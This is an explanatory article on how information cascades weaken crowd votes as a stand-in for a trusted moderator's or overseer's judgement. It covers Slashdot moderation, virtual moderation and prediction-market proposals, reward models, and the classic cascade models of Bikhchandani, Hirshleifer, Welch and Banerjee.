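# Information cascades and crowd ratings as a stand-in for an overseer's judgement

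## Using a crowd's votes in place of an overseer

Crowd rating means judging the quality of things by collecting votes from many people. Websites rank comments, products and answers this way, and AI developers use ratings from large groups to train and compare their models. The votes often stand in for the considered judgement of an overseer, the person or fixed panel whom the designer would trust to decide every case if time allowed. They are a proxy for that judgement, a substitute measurement that is easier to obtain. The tally is the published total or average of the votes.

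Votes can become less informative when voters see how others have voted. A reader who finds forty upvotes on a comment may reasonably assume that forty people had their reasons, and add another without much thought. Economists have studied this behaviour as information cascades since the early 1990s. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own private information. Later people then learn nothing from that choice, so a tally of ten thousand votes could reflect the independent opinions of only a handful of people. That this can happen in theory doesn't establish how often it happens to real ratings, or how much it matters to someone who wanted the overseer's opinion.

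### The moderator who cannot read everything

The simplest case is a discussion forum with one trusted moderator. Readers like the moderator's taste and would be happy to see only what the moderator approves, but comments arrive faster than one person can read them. *Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) studied the technology news site Slashdot, whose users posted 489,948 comments in two months of 2003, or about 8,000 a day. At thirty seconds each, a single moderator would need about 67 hours a day to read them. Larger sites have even more to moderate. MIT Technology Review, citing research by Jhaver and colleagues, reported that 17.4 million posts were removed from Reddit between March and October 2018, about 22% of everything submitted.

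Slashdot relied on its readers to moderate comments. Users with a good record received five points at a time and could spend each one to raise or lower a comment's score by one, on a scale from −1 to 5. Readers could then hide comments below a score they chose. Over the two months, 24,069 people moderated, and paid staff made only 2.4% of the decisions. The site also asked users to rate one another's moderations as fair or unfair, and by that measure the crowd did well, with 92% of the ratings fair.

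The system did less well at correcting its mistakes. When at least two thirds of these second-level raters called a moderation unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time if it was upward and 40% if it was downward. Lampe and Resnick suggested that too few moderators may have looked at the comment again, or that those who did may have followed the existing vote, which would be a cascade. They could not distinguish between these explanations from their logs.

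### Predicting the moderator

Slashdot used the crowd's score as the decision. Two later proposals instead used the crowd to estimate the moderator's judgement, which remained the standard.

In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a method he called virtual moderation. A moderator carefully judges a small share of the comments, while readers vote on comments as usual. A machine-learning model learns how the readers' votes relate to the moderator's decisions, then predicts what the moderator would decide about the comments they never opened. The forum shows or hides comments according to these predictions. Readers still do most of the judging, and the method works only if some of them can tell a good comment from a bad one, because otherwise their votes would contain no pattern for the model to find. Christiano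 suggested that the same method could eventually give each reader a personal view of the discussion, in effect making every reader their own overseer.

A year earlier Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had proposed doing the prediction with money. His *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About* (2015) describes a version of Reddit on which an upvote is a bet that a panel of moderators would call the comment good and a downvote is a bet that it would not. Whoever posts a comment must place the first bet in its favour. The panel judges only 1% of comments, and bettors win or lose according to how well they predicted its score. For the rest, the betting price only determines how prominently the site displays the comment. Since nobody knows in advance which comments the panel will judge, bettors have a financial reason to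 bet carefully on all of them.

Buterin's later post *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (a DAO is an organisation that runs on rules written in software) works through an example with a single moderator, Doug, who has time to check fewer than one post in 10,000. If users bet 40 units of currency on a post and 30 against it, at even odds, only 0.75 of each unit bet in favour is at risk, so that the two sides match. If Doug never looks at the post, everyone gets their money back. Buterin would use the scheme only against spam, scams and other plainly malicious posts. On more subjective questions he wanted votes to record what the community thinks, and a bettor has a reason to predict what Doug will think instead.

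Wei Dai, a computer engineer, compared the two proposals in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016). Dai saw the same idea in both. Ideally, trusted moderators would read every comment, but that is impractical, so a tool predicts their decisions and they read only enough comments to keep it calibrated. Christiano's tool is a statistical model and Buterin's is a market. Dai suggested combining them. Readers would vote to express their own opinions and could separately bet on the moderators' decisions. The model would set the opening odds, anyone who spotted a mistake could profit by betting against it, and moderators would focus on the comments where the model and the bettors disagreed most. Buterin's compulsory opening bet would serve as a refundable deposit and make it more expensive to game the model with fake accounts.

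Christiano replied that an algorithm can place bets like anyone else, which made his scheme a special case of Buterin's. He said most readers would never need to see the market, since they would go on voting while algorithms and a few gamblers turned the votes into bets. One participant in the discussion doubted that many people would comment if they had to pay a deposit first. Another thought any workable system would need far more decisions from trusted evaluators than either proposal allowed for. Nobody in the exchange had data on how many would be needed. Christiano knew of no lower limit, though he granted that moderators must decide some cases, both to reveal how they judge and to move money from bad predictors to good ones.

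The idea of consulting the overseer rarely and predicting the rest also applies outside forums. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a piece from Christiano's blog on AI control, applies it to an autonomous machine that consults a human on perhaps one decision in 100,000 and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. Because the human is consulted so rarely, they can spend hours on each answer. When the overseer is several people, there may be no single judgement to predict. *Venire* (2024) describes a tool for Reddit that uses past moderation logs to predict how each member of a moderation team would handle a case, and recommends a panel vote when the predictions conflict.

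AI developers most often encounter this idea as a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score an AI system's outputs so that training can proceed without a person reading each one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the cost of human feedback as a main reason for using one. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the model to maximise σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the full sequence. The raters may be paid labellers or, as in *Users as Annotators* (2025), the system's ordinary users. In this basic method the reward model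 learns to predict the raters' own choices, whereas in virtual moderation the model tries to match a separate moderator's decisions.

### Votes as a verdict and votes as evidence

A designer can use a crowd's votes in two ways. One is to add them up and treat the total as the verdict, as Slashdot did. The other is to treat each person's vote as evidence about what the overseer would decide, and to learn from a sample of the overseer's decisions how much weight to give that person's votes.

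The results can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A moderator has judged a sample of comments and approved half of them. Three readers voted on every comment in the sample, and all three then vote on a new comment that the moderator has not seen.

| Reader | Upvoted, of comments the moderator approved | Upvoted, of comments the moderator hid | Vote on the new comment | Effect on the odds of approval |
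|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | Down | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 |
| B | 90% | 90% | Up | 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 |
| C | 30% | 60% | Up | 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 |

The comment has two upvotes and one downvote, so a site that goes by the tally shows it. But Reader B upvotes nearly everything, so B's vote provides no evidence. Reader C tends to like what the moderator hides. Starting from even odds and multiplying by the effect of each vote gives odds of 0.125, or an 11% chance that the moderator would approve.

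The multiplication assumes that the three readers vote independently of one another once the moderator's verdict is fixed. If C could see A's vote and usually copied it, counting both would count one opinion twice. A model trained on enough of the moderator's decisions can correct for this by giving C's vote less weight, but it cannot recover C's own impression if C set it aside to copy A. Calibrated votes are therefore a better proxy for the moderator's judgement than a raw tally, but cascades make both less accurate.

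### Two ways for a tally to miss

A voter's private signal is what the voter learns from the item itself, before seeing anyone else's vote. In independent voting, people vote without seeing other votes, so they rely mostly on their private signals. In sequential voting, people vote one after another and can see the earlier votes or the running total. Comparing the two procedures makes it possible to split a tally's error into parts with different causes.

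Aggregation loss is the gap between the tally that a crowd produces by voting sequentially and the tally that the same crowd would have produced by voting independently. Suppose an office of twenty tries two brands of coffee, and everyone ticks a favourite on a shared sheet. The first three people happen to prefer brand A. Several later voters can hardly taste a difference, so they follow the ticks they see, and the sheet ends at 16 to 4 for A. A secret ballot would have given 11 to 9 for B. The office buys the coffee that fewer people preferred, which it could have avoided just by collecting the votes privately.

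Standing disagreement is the gap between the crowd's independent verdict and the overseer's. A head teacher might hold a secret ballot of pupils to find out which of two maths teachers explains algebra better. Even without copying each other, the pupils might choose the one who tells better jokes. Asking twice as many pupils would only measure their preference more precisely.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, analysed a survey in which 863 registered users of a news site's comment section each judged ten real comments that raised questions of abuse, hate speech or privacy. The users saw only the text, not each other's decisions. They chose to publish in 66% of their decisions, while the site's professional moderators had approved half of the comments. Users and moderators agreed 54% of the time, little better than chance. The results for individual comments imply that the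 majority of users matched the moderators on only four of the ten, though users split almost evenly on two. Ten comments are a small sample, and the users judged without the surrounding thread, so some of the gap may come from missing context. Barnoy also declines to treat the professionals as the correct standard. Still, a site owner who wanted the professionals' judgement could not have relied on these users' votes, even with 863 independent votes on each comment.

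The two gaps add up. With S for the sequential tally, I for the independent one and O for the overseer's score,

S − O = (S − I) + (I − O),

where the first bracket is aggregation loss and the second is standing disagreement. They can also pull in opposite directions. If the overseer would give a film 5.5 out of ten and an independent crowd 7, a run of early low scores might drag the sequential average down to 5.8. The tally then lands close to the overseer by accident, and a study that compared only S with O would find nothing wrong.

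### The argument against trusting the tally

Agreement among voters does not by itself show that a cascade has occurred. Voters may act alike, which is called herding, because each of them can see that a comment is good. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that people who could observe all their predecessors' private signals would also end up acting alike, and would settle on the correct choice. The case against relying on a crowd's tally therefore needs more than unanimity.

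1. Voters see earlier votes, or their total, before they vote.
2. They vote for their best overall estimate of the item's quality, with the earlier votes taken into account, and not for their own impression.
3. A vote is too coarse, and private signals are too weak, for one dissenter's evidence to show.
4. Voters and overseer are judging the same quality.

The tally therefore soon stops gaining information, and it is sometimes wrong in a way that more votes of the same kind will not correct.

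Designers can partly control whether voters see earlier votes. In the discussion under Buterin's later post, a developer from a company building a similar system said the company kept bets hidden to avoid herding.

The claim about what people vote for is harder to settle. In the simplest cascade model, everyone receives a payoff of 1 for a choice that matches the truth and 0 otherwise, so nobody gains by following a private impression when the earlier choices outweigh it. A forum reader receives no such payoff and may upvote a comment because it was funny. Paying people to predict the moderator's judgement, as Buterin proposed, would bring their incentives closer to those in the model.

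The coarseness of votes matters because an upvote looks the same whether the voter was certain or nearly voted the other way. A score out of ten, or a bet whose size the bettor chooses, gives people more room to show doubt.

Only the requirement that voters and overseer judge the same quality links the crowd's verdict to the overseer's. Sequential voting can keep a crowd's private signals out of the votes whether or not an overseer exists. When voters and overseer share a standard, a large crowd's independent verdict is a good guide to the overseer's, and aggregation loss causes most of the error. If they judge different qualities, a designer could hide every earlier vote, recover exactly what the crowd thinks, and still have the wrong answer.

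## The cascade model and what it predicts for a tally

If the voters and the overseer do judge the same quality, we can calculate exactly, under simple assumptions, how much of a crowd's knowledge sequential voting loses. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* to explain why a society can settle on one way of doing things and then abruptly drop it. In one of their examples, which is close to crowd rating, a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper has good reason to doubt it, and may reject it whatever they think on reading it.

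The basic cascade model describes people deciding one after another whether to adopt a new behaviour. It applies just as well to readers voting on a comment.

### The model, voter by voter

In the model, a comment is either good or bad, and the two are equally likely before anyone reads it. Readers arrive one at a time, and each forms an impression of the comment, called the private signal, which is right with probability p. This probability is above one half and the same for everyone, and readers make mistakes independently. Each reader sees all the earlier votes but not the impressions behind them. They vote for the verdict that is more likely to be right given those votes and their own impression, and toss a coin if the two verdicts are equally likely. Everyone knows these rules and knows that everyone else follows them.

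The first reader has only their own impression to go on, so they vote according to it. Anyone who sees the vote therefore knows what the impression was.

Suppose the first reader upvoted. If the second reader also likes the comment, they upvote too. If they dislike it, their unfavourable impression and the first reader's favourable one are equally reliable and cancel out, so they toss a coin.

The third reader's vote depends on whether the first two agreed. If they split, their impressions must have been opposite, so the third reader is in the same position as the first. If both upvoted, the first reader certainly liked the comment and the second probably did, but may have disliked it and tossed a coin. With p = 0.7, two upvotes make the odds about 3 to 1 that the comment is good. A third reader who dislikes it should cut those odds by a factor of 7/3, to about 1.3 to 1. The comment is still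 more likely to be good than bad, so the third reader upvotes it whether or not they like it.

The fourth reader can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third vote. They are in the same position as the third reader, so they upvote too, and so does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, and two downvotes start one in the other direction.

The net score, upvotes minus downvotes, summarises the whole voting history. At zero, readers vote their own impression. At +1 or −1, a reader whose impression disagrees with the score votes at random. At +2 or −2, readers start copying the majority and never stop. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only the net score learns as much as one who sees every vote, so a site can't prevent cascades by showing only the net score. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) applies the model to people choosing the better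 of two items and finds the same threshold, with copying starting once one item leads by two votes.

Cascades begin quickly. The first two readers split with probability p(1 − p), which is always less than a quarter. If no cascade has begun, each later pair has the same chance of starting one, so the probability of reaching the eleventh reader without a cascade is below 0.1%. With p = 0.7, an average of two and a half readers vote before the copying begins.

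### How often the crowd settles on the right answer

The chance that the crowd ends up right follows from the first two votes. Assume the comment is good. The first reader upvotes with probability p. The second then upvotes either because they like it, with probability p, or because they dislike it and the coin lands that way, with probability (1 − p)/2. Multiplying gives p(p + 1)/2 for two upvotes. If the pair splits, the process starts again from zero, so splits affect only how long it takes. Dividing by the chance that a pair does not split, which is 1 − p(1 − p), gives

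P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The table compares this with other ways of using the same people. In the third column, a reader who is exactly undecided follows their own impression instead of tossing a coin, and the formula becomes p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]. The last column gives the chance that a majority of 25 independent voters is right.

| Accuracy of one reader | Cascade, coin toss when undecided | Cascade, own impression when undecided | Majority of 25 independent votes |
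|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Sequential voting is only a little more reliable than a single reader. At each of these three levels of accuracy, an endless line of readers who toss coins when undecided is less reliable than a majority of three secret ballots. If undecided readers follow their own impressions instead, the line is about as reliable as a majority of five. Both results are the same for a site with a thousand voters as for one with a million.

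The loss is greatest when individual readers are least reliable, which is when a designer would most want to combine many of them. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare how much the crowd improves on a single person with how much pooling everyone's private signals would. In the coin-toss model, the crowd always gets less than half of the possible improvement. It gets about 18% when readers are right 70% of the time, and almost none when they are barely better than chance.

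A cascade can form without anyone being lazy or conformist. A third reader who voted their own impression would be wrong slightly more often, but everyone after them would have one more opinion to work with. Voters in the model have no reason to accept more errors for the benefit of others.

### Banerjee's restaurants

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. In his introductory example, 100 people choose one after another between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first.

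The first person goes to A. The second person can tell that the first had a tip for A, which cancels their own tip for B, so they rely on the 51% prior in favour of A and go there too. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and also goes to A. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had gone to B, the third would have followed, and so would everyone else.

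The rest of the paper uses a different model, with infinitely many options, represented by the points on a line, of which exactly one is correct. Choosing it earns a reward, and choosing anything else earns nothing, however close. Each person receives a tip with probability α, and a tip is correct with probability β. People without a tip copy someone who may have had one. Once two people have chosen the same option, everyone else follows them, except someone whose own tip matches an option already chosen. That person knows the tip is correct, because two people would never choose the same wrong point by chance.

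In a large population, the probability that nobody ever finds the correct option is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)].

If half the people have tips and half of the tips are correct, this is one third. If the same people chose independently, they would be almost certain to find the answer, because about a quarter of them would choose it. Banerjee shows that a large enough group would do better if the first few people could not see the others' choices.

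The two models lose information for different reasons. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, the reason is that people have only two options. People in Banerjee's model can choose any point on the line, but a near miss is worth nothing, so they have no reason to move slightly towards their own tip. An up-or-down vote on a comment is closer to the first model, and the restaurant story shows what happens in that model when one verdict starts slightly ahead.

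### A forum where most posts are good

Most forums have a starting expectation of this kind, because readers know roughly how good a typical post is. In *Information cascades*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Johnicholas (2009) works through an example in which 60% of posts are good and the rest are bad. Readers judge a post correctly 80% of the time, can see the votes so far, and try to vote according to the post's true quality.

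The calculation is easiest in odds. Before anyone reads a post, the odds that it is good are 3:2. A good post is four times as likely as a bad one to make a favourable impression, so a favourable impression multiplies the odds by four and an unfavourable one divides them by four. Johnicholas works through the case of an initial upvote. The same arithmetic applies to an initial downvote, and the table shows both.

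| Net score | Odds that the post is good | If the next reader likes it | If the next reader dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6:1 | 24:1, votes up | 3:2, votes up |
| 0 | 3:2 | 6:1, votes up | 3:8, votes down |
| −1 | 3:8 | 3:2, votes up | 3:32, votes down |
| −2 | 3:32 | 3:8, votes down | 3:128, votes down |

At a score of +1, the next reader votes up whether or not they like the post, because the earlier upvote and the forum's good reputation together outweigh one reader's dislike. A single upvote is therefore enough to start an approving cascade. A rejecting cascade takes two net downvotes. After only one, a reader who likes the post still thinks it is more likely good than bad and votes up, which brings the score back to zero.

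A good post gets an upvote from its first reader 80% of the time. Otherwise its score drops to −1, and from there it has an 80% chance of returning to zero and starting again. If A is the chance that a good post ends in endless approval, then A = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × A, which gives 95%. For a bad post the upvote and downvote chances are reversed, so its chance of endless approval is B = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × B, which gives 24%.

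Out of 1,000 posts, the crowd would approve about 571 good ones and 95 bad ones. It would reject 305 bad ones and 29 good ones. About 86% of approved posts would therefore be good. These are the same 6:1 odds as after the first upvote, and they don't change whether the score is 10 or 10,000, so 10,000 upvotes are no stronger evidence of quality than one person's opinion.

If the share of good posts is anywhere between 50% and 80%, one upvote still starts approval and two net downvotes still start rejection, so a good post's chance of approval stays at 95% and a bad post's at 24%. Above 80%, even a first reader who dislikes a post should conclude that it is probably good and upvote it. Every post would then get only upvotes, and nobody could learn anything from the scores. A forum's good reputation can therefore make its votes less informative about any particular post, at least when readers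 vote for their best overall estimate.

In a comment on Johnicholas's post, Hal Finney compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Cooperating here means voting the opinion you formed on your own, even after the consensus has changed your mind.

### Adding an overseer

So far the standard has been the post's true quality, not an overseer's judgement of it. Suppose the forum has a moderator whose considered judgement matches the true quality 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the readers' mistakes.

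The cascaded verdict is correct for 876 of the 1,000 posts, the 571 good ones it approves and the 305 bad ones it rejects. It matches the moderator when both are right or both are wrong:

0.876 × 0.9 + 0.124 × 0.1 = 0.80.

A large independent vote would almost always be correct and match the moderator on 90% of posts. Standing disagreement accounts for the other ten percentage points, and aggregation loss lowers agreement by about ten more.

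Hiding the votes helps a designer most on questions where the moderator and the crowd share a standard, so that an independent vote would be a good proxy for the moderator's judgement. If the moderator agreed with the true quality only 60% of the time, a large independent vote would match the moderator on 60% of posts and the cascaded verdict would match on about 58%, so preventing cascades would gain two or three points.

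These figures would change if the moderator and the readers tended to make the same mistakes. They might all overrate confident writing, for example. The cascaded verdict would then match the moderator's more often without being a better guide to quality.

### Early votes and luck

Under the model, a tally stops gaining information after the first few votes, so the items with the highest scores should be no better on average than items whose cascades have just begun. The model also predicts that votes come in opposing pairs until a cascade begins and then all go the same way. A tally of 700 upvotes and 300 downvotes would therefore need 300 split pairs in a row, which is practically impossible. If a site has many such tallies, its voters must depart from the model.

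The model also predicts that the order in which people arrive can decide the outcome, which economists call path dependence. Suppose eight readers vote on a comment that six of them like and two dislike, under the original rules and with no starting expectation either way. If the two who dislike it come first, both vote down, the other six follow, and the score ends at −8. If they come last, it ends at +8. A secret ballot would give +4 in either case.

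So two equally good crowds can reach opposite verdicts on the same item. With readers who are right 70% of the time, two separate crowds would reach opposite final verdicts on the same comment 37% of the time, while two secret ballots of 25 people each would disagree only about 3% of the time. Banerjee likewise concludes that the outcome of his model varies widely from one play of the game to the next, because the first few tips decide where the crowd forms. With the LessWrong example's numbers, two copies of the forum would disagree on about 36% of bad posts but only 9% of good ones, because a single lucky upvote is enough to save a bad post.

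A researcher can test this prediction without knowing which items are really good, by showing the same items to several separate groups and comparing the results.

### Why a long run can be easy to overturn

Even a cascade of 10,000 votes reflects only the opinions of the first few readers, so everyone in it is fairly close to changing their mind. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called this fragility and showed that a public signal less reliable than a single person's private one can break a long-lasting cascade.

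Suppose a bad comment has attracted 10,000 upvotes from readers who are right 70% of the time, after a cascade that began with the first two votes. A volunteer then posts a public note calling it bad, and everyone knows that such notes are right only 60% of the time. The note lowers the odds that the comment is good from about 3:1 to about 2:1. A reader who dislikes the comment now has slightly more reason to vote down than up, so readers start voting their own impressions again. One upvote would restart the approving cascade, while two downvotes in a row would start a rejecting one. The crowd ends up rejecting the bad comment 62% of the time. If the comment were good and the note mistaken, the crowd would turn against it only 11% of the time.

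The note changes how people vote from then on, but the displayed total would still need 10,000 net downvotes to get back to zero. Readers who saw only that total might not realise that anything had happened. On a site that ranks by lifetime score, a mistake could stay near the top long after new voters had begun to reject it.

Occasional outside information can improve a crowd's final verdict considerably. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a crowd of 1,000 people whose individual impressions are each right 75% of the time. With no public signals, the crowd ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal, as reliable as one person's impression, and to 98% with an average of ten.

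Fragility also helps to distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. If people follow a crowd because they fear punishment or enjoy fitting in, a larger crowd should be harder to shift, whereas in a cascade the size of the crowd makes no difference. The 1992 paper describes a New Mexico village where the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn went from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. The quick reversal fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it, because growers who had adopted the corn entirely on their own judgement might have given it up just as fast after eating it.

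### How a better-informed early voter can make the result worse

In the cascade model, having the best judges vote first can backfire, because later voters know that the first voter is better informed and immediately defer to that voter.

If the first reader is right 71% of the time and the others would be right 70% of the time on their own, a second reader who disagrees with the first will copy the first reader's opinion, because it is slightly stronger evidence than their own. Every later reader does the same, so the final verdict repeats the first reader's opinion and is right 71% of the time.

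If the first reader is instead slightly worse than the others, right 69% of the time, a second reader who disagrees has slightly more reason to trust their own impression than the first vote, and votes accordingly. The third reader therefore sees two votes that reflect the voters' own impressions, and later readers sometimes see more. Working through the possible sequences as before shows that the final verdict is right about 80% of the time, nine points more often than when the first reader was right 71% of the time.

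Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, in general, everyone after the second person is better off if the first person is slightly less accurate than the rest than if they are slightly more accurate. The harm comes from the advantage being small. Everyone would also copy a first reader who was right 95% of the time, but the crowd would then be right 95% of the time, which is better than it could manage on its own. If the first voter were the overseer, and the readers knew it, the tally would repeat the overseer's verdict.

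A public label has the same effect as an expert first voter. If a site displayed an automatic quality rating before anyone had voted, and that rating was right 71% of the time, even the first reader would follow it, and no vote would reveal anyone's own opinion. A label that appears after a cascade has begun can't do this damage, because the votes have already stopped revealing what people think, so any new information is a gain.

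Training all the readers can also make the crowd less accurate if it reduces only one kind of mistake. In *Observational Learning with a Budget*, Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) studied how a planner should divide a limited budget between helping people recognise good items and helping them recognise bad ones. In their starting case, people are right 70% of the time about both kinds of item and follow their own impressions when undecided. The crowd then reaches the correct cascade 84% of the time. A very slight improvement in spotting bad items alone reduces this to about 75%. People who are better at spotting bad items approve fewer of them by mistake, so an approval becomes slightly stronger evidence than a rejection. One approval is then enough to outweigh the next person's unfavourable impression, so copying can start after one approval instead of two. Larger improvements eventually make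 up for the loss.

In the basic model, experts do more good by voting late. A reader who is much better informed than the earlier ones may be confident enough to vote against a cascade, and others who know how good that reader's judgement is then have a reason to reconsider. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, do something similar.

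## Whether voting meets the model's conditions

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch built the cascade model for people who choose something for themselves and live with the result, like the New Mexico corn growers. Readers who vote on a comment are in a different position, and the model's calculations apply to them only if they see the earlier votes, vote according to their best overall estimate of the comment's quality, and cannot show how strong their own evidence is.

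### Seeing the earlier votes

Sites that print a score beside every item seem to meet the first condition easily, though some voters arrive before a score has formed and others ignore it. In theory, a few such voters can be enough to correct the whole crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise a model by Bohren (2016) in which each voter sees either all the earlier votes or none of them, and nobody can tell which kind of voter cast a given vote. The voters who see none keep adding independent opinions, and eventually enough of them disagree with a mistaken cascade to end it. If the voters who see the earlier votes have a roughly accurate idea of how many others see them, they are certain to reach the right verdict eventually.

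If voters underestimate how much copying goes on, they mistake a long run of upvotes for many separate opinions. They grow more confident as the run gets longer, even though the verdict may be wrong. Unlike a cascade in the basic model, such a run becomes harder to overturn with every vote. If voters overestimate the copying, a few dissenting votes are enough to change their minds, and their opinion never settles. Underestimating is probably the more common mistake, since Bikhchandani and colleagues report that people typically fail to allow for what others could see. Partial visibility therefore changes the problem but doesn't remove it.

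Which votes a site displays also matters. Many sites show only approvals, as "likes". Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), also covered in the survey, studied people who see how many others have adopted something but not how many declined, and who don't know their own place in the queue. A cascade of rejection can't start here. If seeing no likes were enough to make people reject an item, the first visitor would reject it and so would everyone else, so the absence of likes would carry no information. A cascade of approval can start, and in a large enough crowd it always does, whether the item is good or bad. A view counter would change this, because Herrera and Hörner (2013) found that when people have some idea of how many came before them, they can read few likes as a sign that most visitors were unimpressed, and rejection can spread as well.

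Making earlier votes slightly harder to see can improve the record for later voters. If looking up the votes takes some effort, early voters won't bother, because there is little to learn yet. They vote on their own impressions, so people who look later find a more informative record.

### What a voter gains by being right

The most serious objection to applying the model came from jimrandomh, whose comment on Johnicholas's post contrasted voting with choosing a restaurant. Diners want the better meal, so they have good reason to follow the crowd. So do book buyers who rely on best-seller lists, and some publishers have exploited this by buying copies of their own books. A voter gets nothing for being right except the satisfaction of having made the score more accurate. Since the score is most useful when it reflects every voter's own evidence, jimrandomh concluded that voters should ignore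 the votes already cast.

Another commenter, gmweinberg, made the same distinction between voting and betting. Someone who wants to inform later readers should give their own assessment, and only someone who stands to win by being right has a reason to take the earlier votes into account.

The objection is correct as a point about the model. Vladimir Nesov noted in the same discussion that odds of 6:1 in favour of a post aren't a reason to upvote it until we know what the voter wants. Johnicholas agreed, and said the example assumed that voters try to vote according to the post's true quality. Without that assumption, we can calculate what voters believe about the post but can't predict how they will vote.

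Hal Finney's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is the best reply. Voting your own opinion is a favour to later readers, and people often fail to do favours. The comparison is a little loose, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting, but it isn't obvious what a voter gains by following the consensus. Jess Riedel pointed out that nobody on the site faced a penalty for voting against the crowd.

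Doing the favour may be harder than wanting to. A reader who sees a score of 40 beside the title never forms the independent opinion that Finney asked voters to express. They would have to guess what they would have thought without seeing the score, and they might follow the crowd while sincerely believing the opinion was their own. So incentives don't force forum voters to behave as they do in the model, but experiments can test whether they do so anyway.

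Where a site does pay people to be right, as in Buterin's scheme, the objection no longer applies, and bettors should use every clue, including earlier bets. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that anyone who wants useful feedback should not turn it into a bet, and another asked what that meant for prediction markets. Part of the answer is that the size of a bet shows how sure the bettor is.

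### Voting towards a target score

Some voters look at a post's score and vote to counteract it. In the 2009 discussion, John_Maxwell asked what to do about a post that seems marginally good but has a much higher score than better posts. Voters could upvote such a post because they approve of it or downvote it because they think its score is too high.

In *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, Harth described giving a post a strong downvote that would have been a weak upvote if the post's karma (LessWrong's name for the score) had been lower. A commenter called jimmy defended the practice. If everyone votes this way, the score settles near the median of the scores voters think the post should have, because at that point as many voters want to raise it as lower it. The score then measures how much people like a post. jimmy argued that under ordinary voting, a post that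 everyone finds barely worth an upvote would beat one that half the readers consider extremely important.

Others replied that a median hides posts that only a minority loves. If 45% of readers love a post and 55% find it mediocre, the median target score is mediocre. If readers instead voted their own opinions and the unimpressed ones abstained, the 45% would lift the post well above most others.

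The order of voting also matters. Suppose 40 readers like a post, 40 dislike it, and 20 think it deserves a score of about zero and vote to move it there. If those who dislike it vote first, the score falls to −40, the 20 raise it to −20, and those who like it raise it to +20. If the first and last groups swap places, the score ends at −20. One critic in the thread called the balancing votes "spitevotes" and said they only added noise. Someone replying in *How should EA Forum readers vote on comments/posts/tags*, a similar discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the practice uncooperative because it cancels other people's votes.

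Target voting doesn't produce cascades of the standard kind. When a post's score is 30, a reader with a target of 50 will upvote it and a reader with a target of 10 will downvote it, so each vote still depends on the voter's own opinion. But voters can still copy each other if the current score influences their targets. One respondent in Harth's thread said they would treat the current score as evidence of a post's value to the community when deciding what its score should be.

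A downvote cast when a post's score is 200 may come from someone who quite likes the post, while a downvote at 2 probably doesn't. To predict an overseer's judgement from the votes, a statistical model of the kind Christiano proposed would therefore need data on the score each voter saw. It would also have to account for people who switch methods. Another respondent voted on simple reaction when the score was between 1 and about 25, and strategically outside that range.

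### Elections, where one vote may decide the outcome

Economists have also studied people who vote in turn and share an interest in the result. These voters have a reason to care about being right, but that reason can lead them to disregard earlier votes.

Suppose a committee of five votes one at a time on whether to fund a project, with three yes votes needed to pass it. Good and bad projects are equally common, and every member's impression is equally reliable. The first two members vote yes, and the third thinks the project is bad. In the cascade model, the third member would follow the first two and vote yes. In this committee, however, the third vote matters only if both of the last two members vote no, since a yes from either would pass the project anyway. If everyone else votes their own impression, the other four impressions then cancel out, two against two, so the third member should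 rely on their own and vote no.

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, proved a general version of this. If everyone in a secret ballot between two options follows the same strategy, which uses their own information, and nobody could do better by changing strategy, then the same holds when people vote in any order and see the earlier votes. Each voter already acts as though the others were split so evenly that one vote would settle the matter, so the earlier votes reveal only who voted which way. That doesn't help when everyone is equally well informed.

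A run of identical votes is hard to interpret. Dekel and Piccione describe elections in which early voters use their own information and later ones all vote the same way whatever their own information suggests, yet the outcome is the same as in a secret ballot. They also found that when voters share the same aim but some are better informed, it can be best for the better informed to vote first, whereas the cascade model usually favours having them vote last. Both rules have exceptions, and Dekel and Piccione say that exceptions to theirs are easy to construct.

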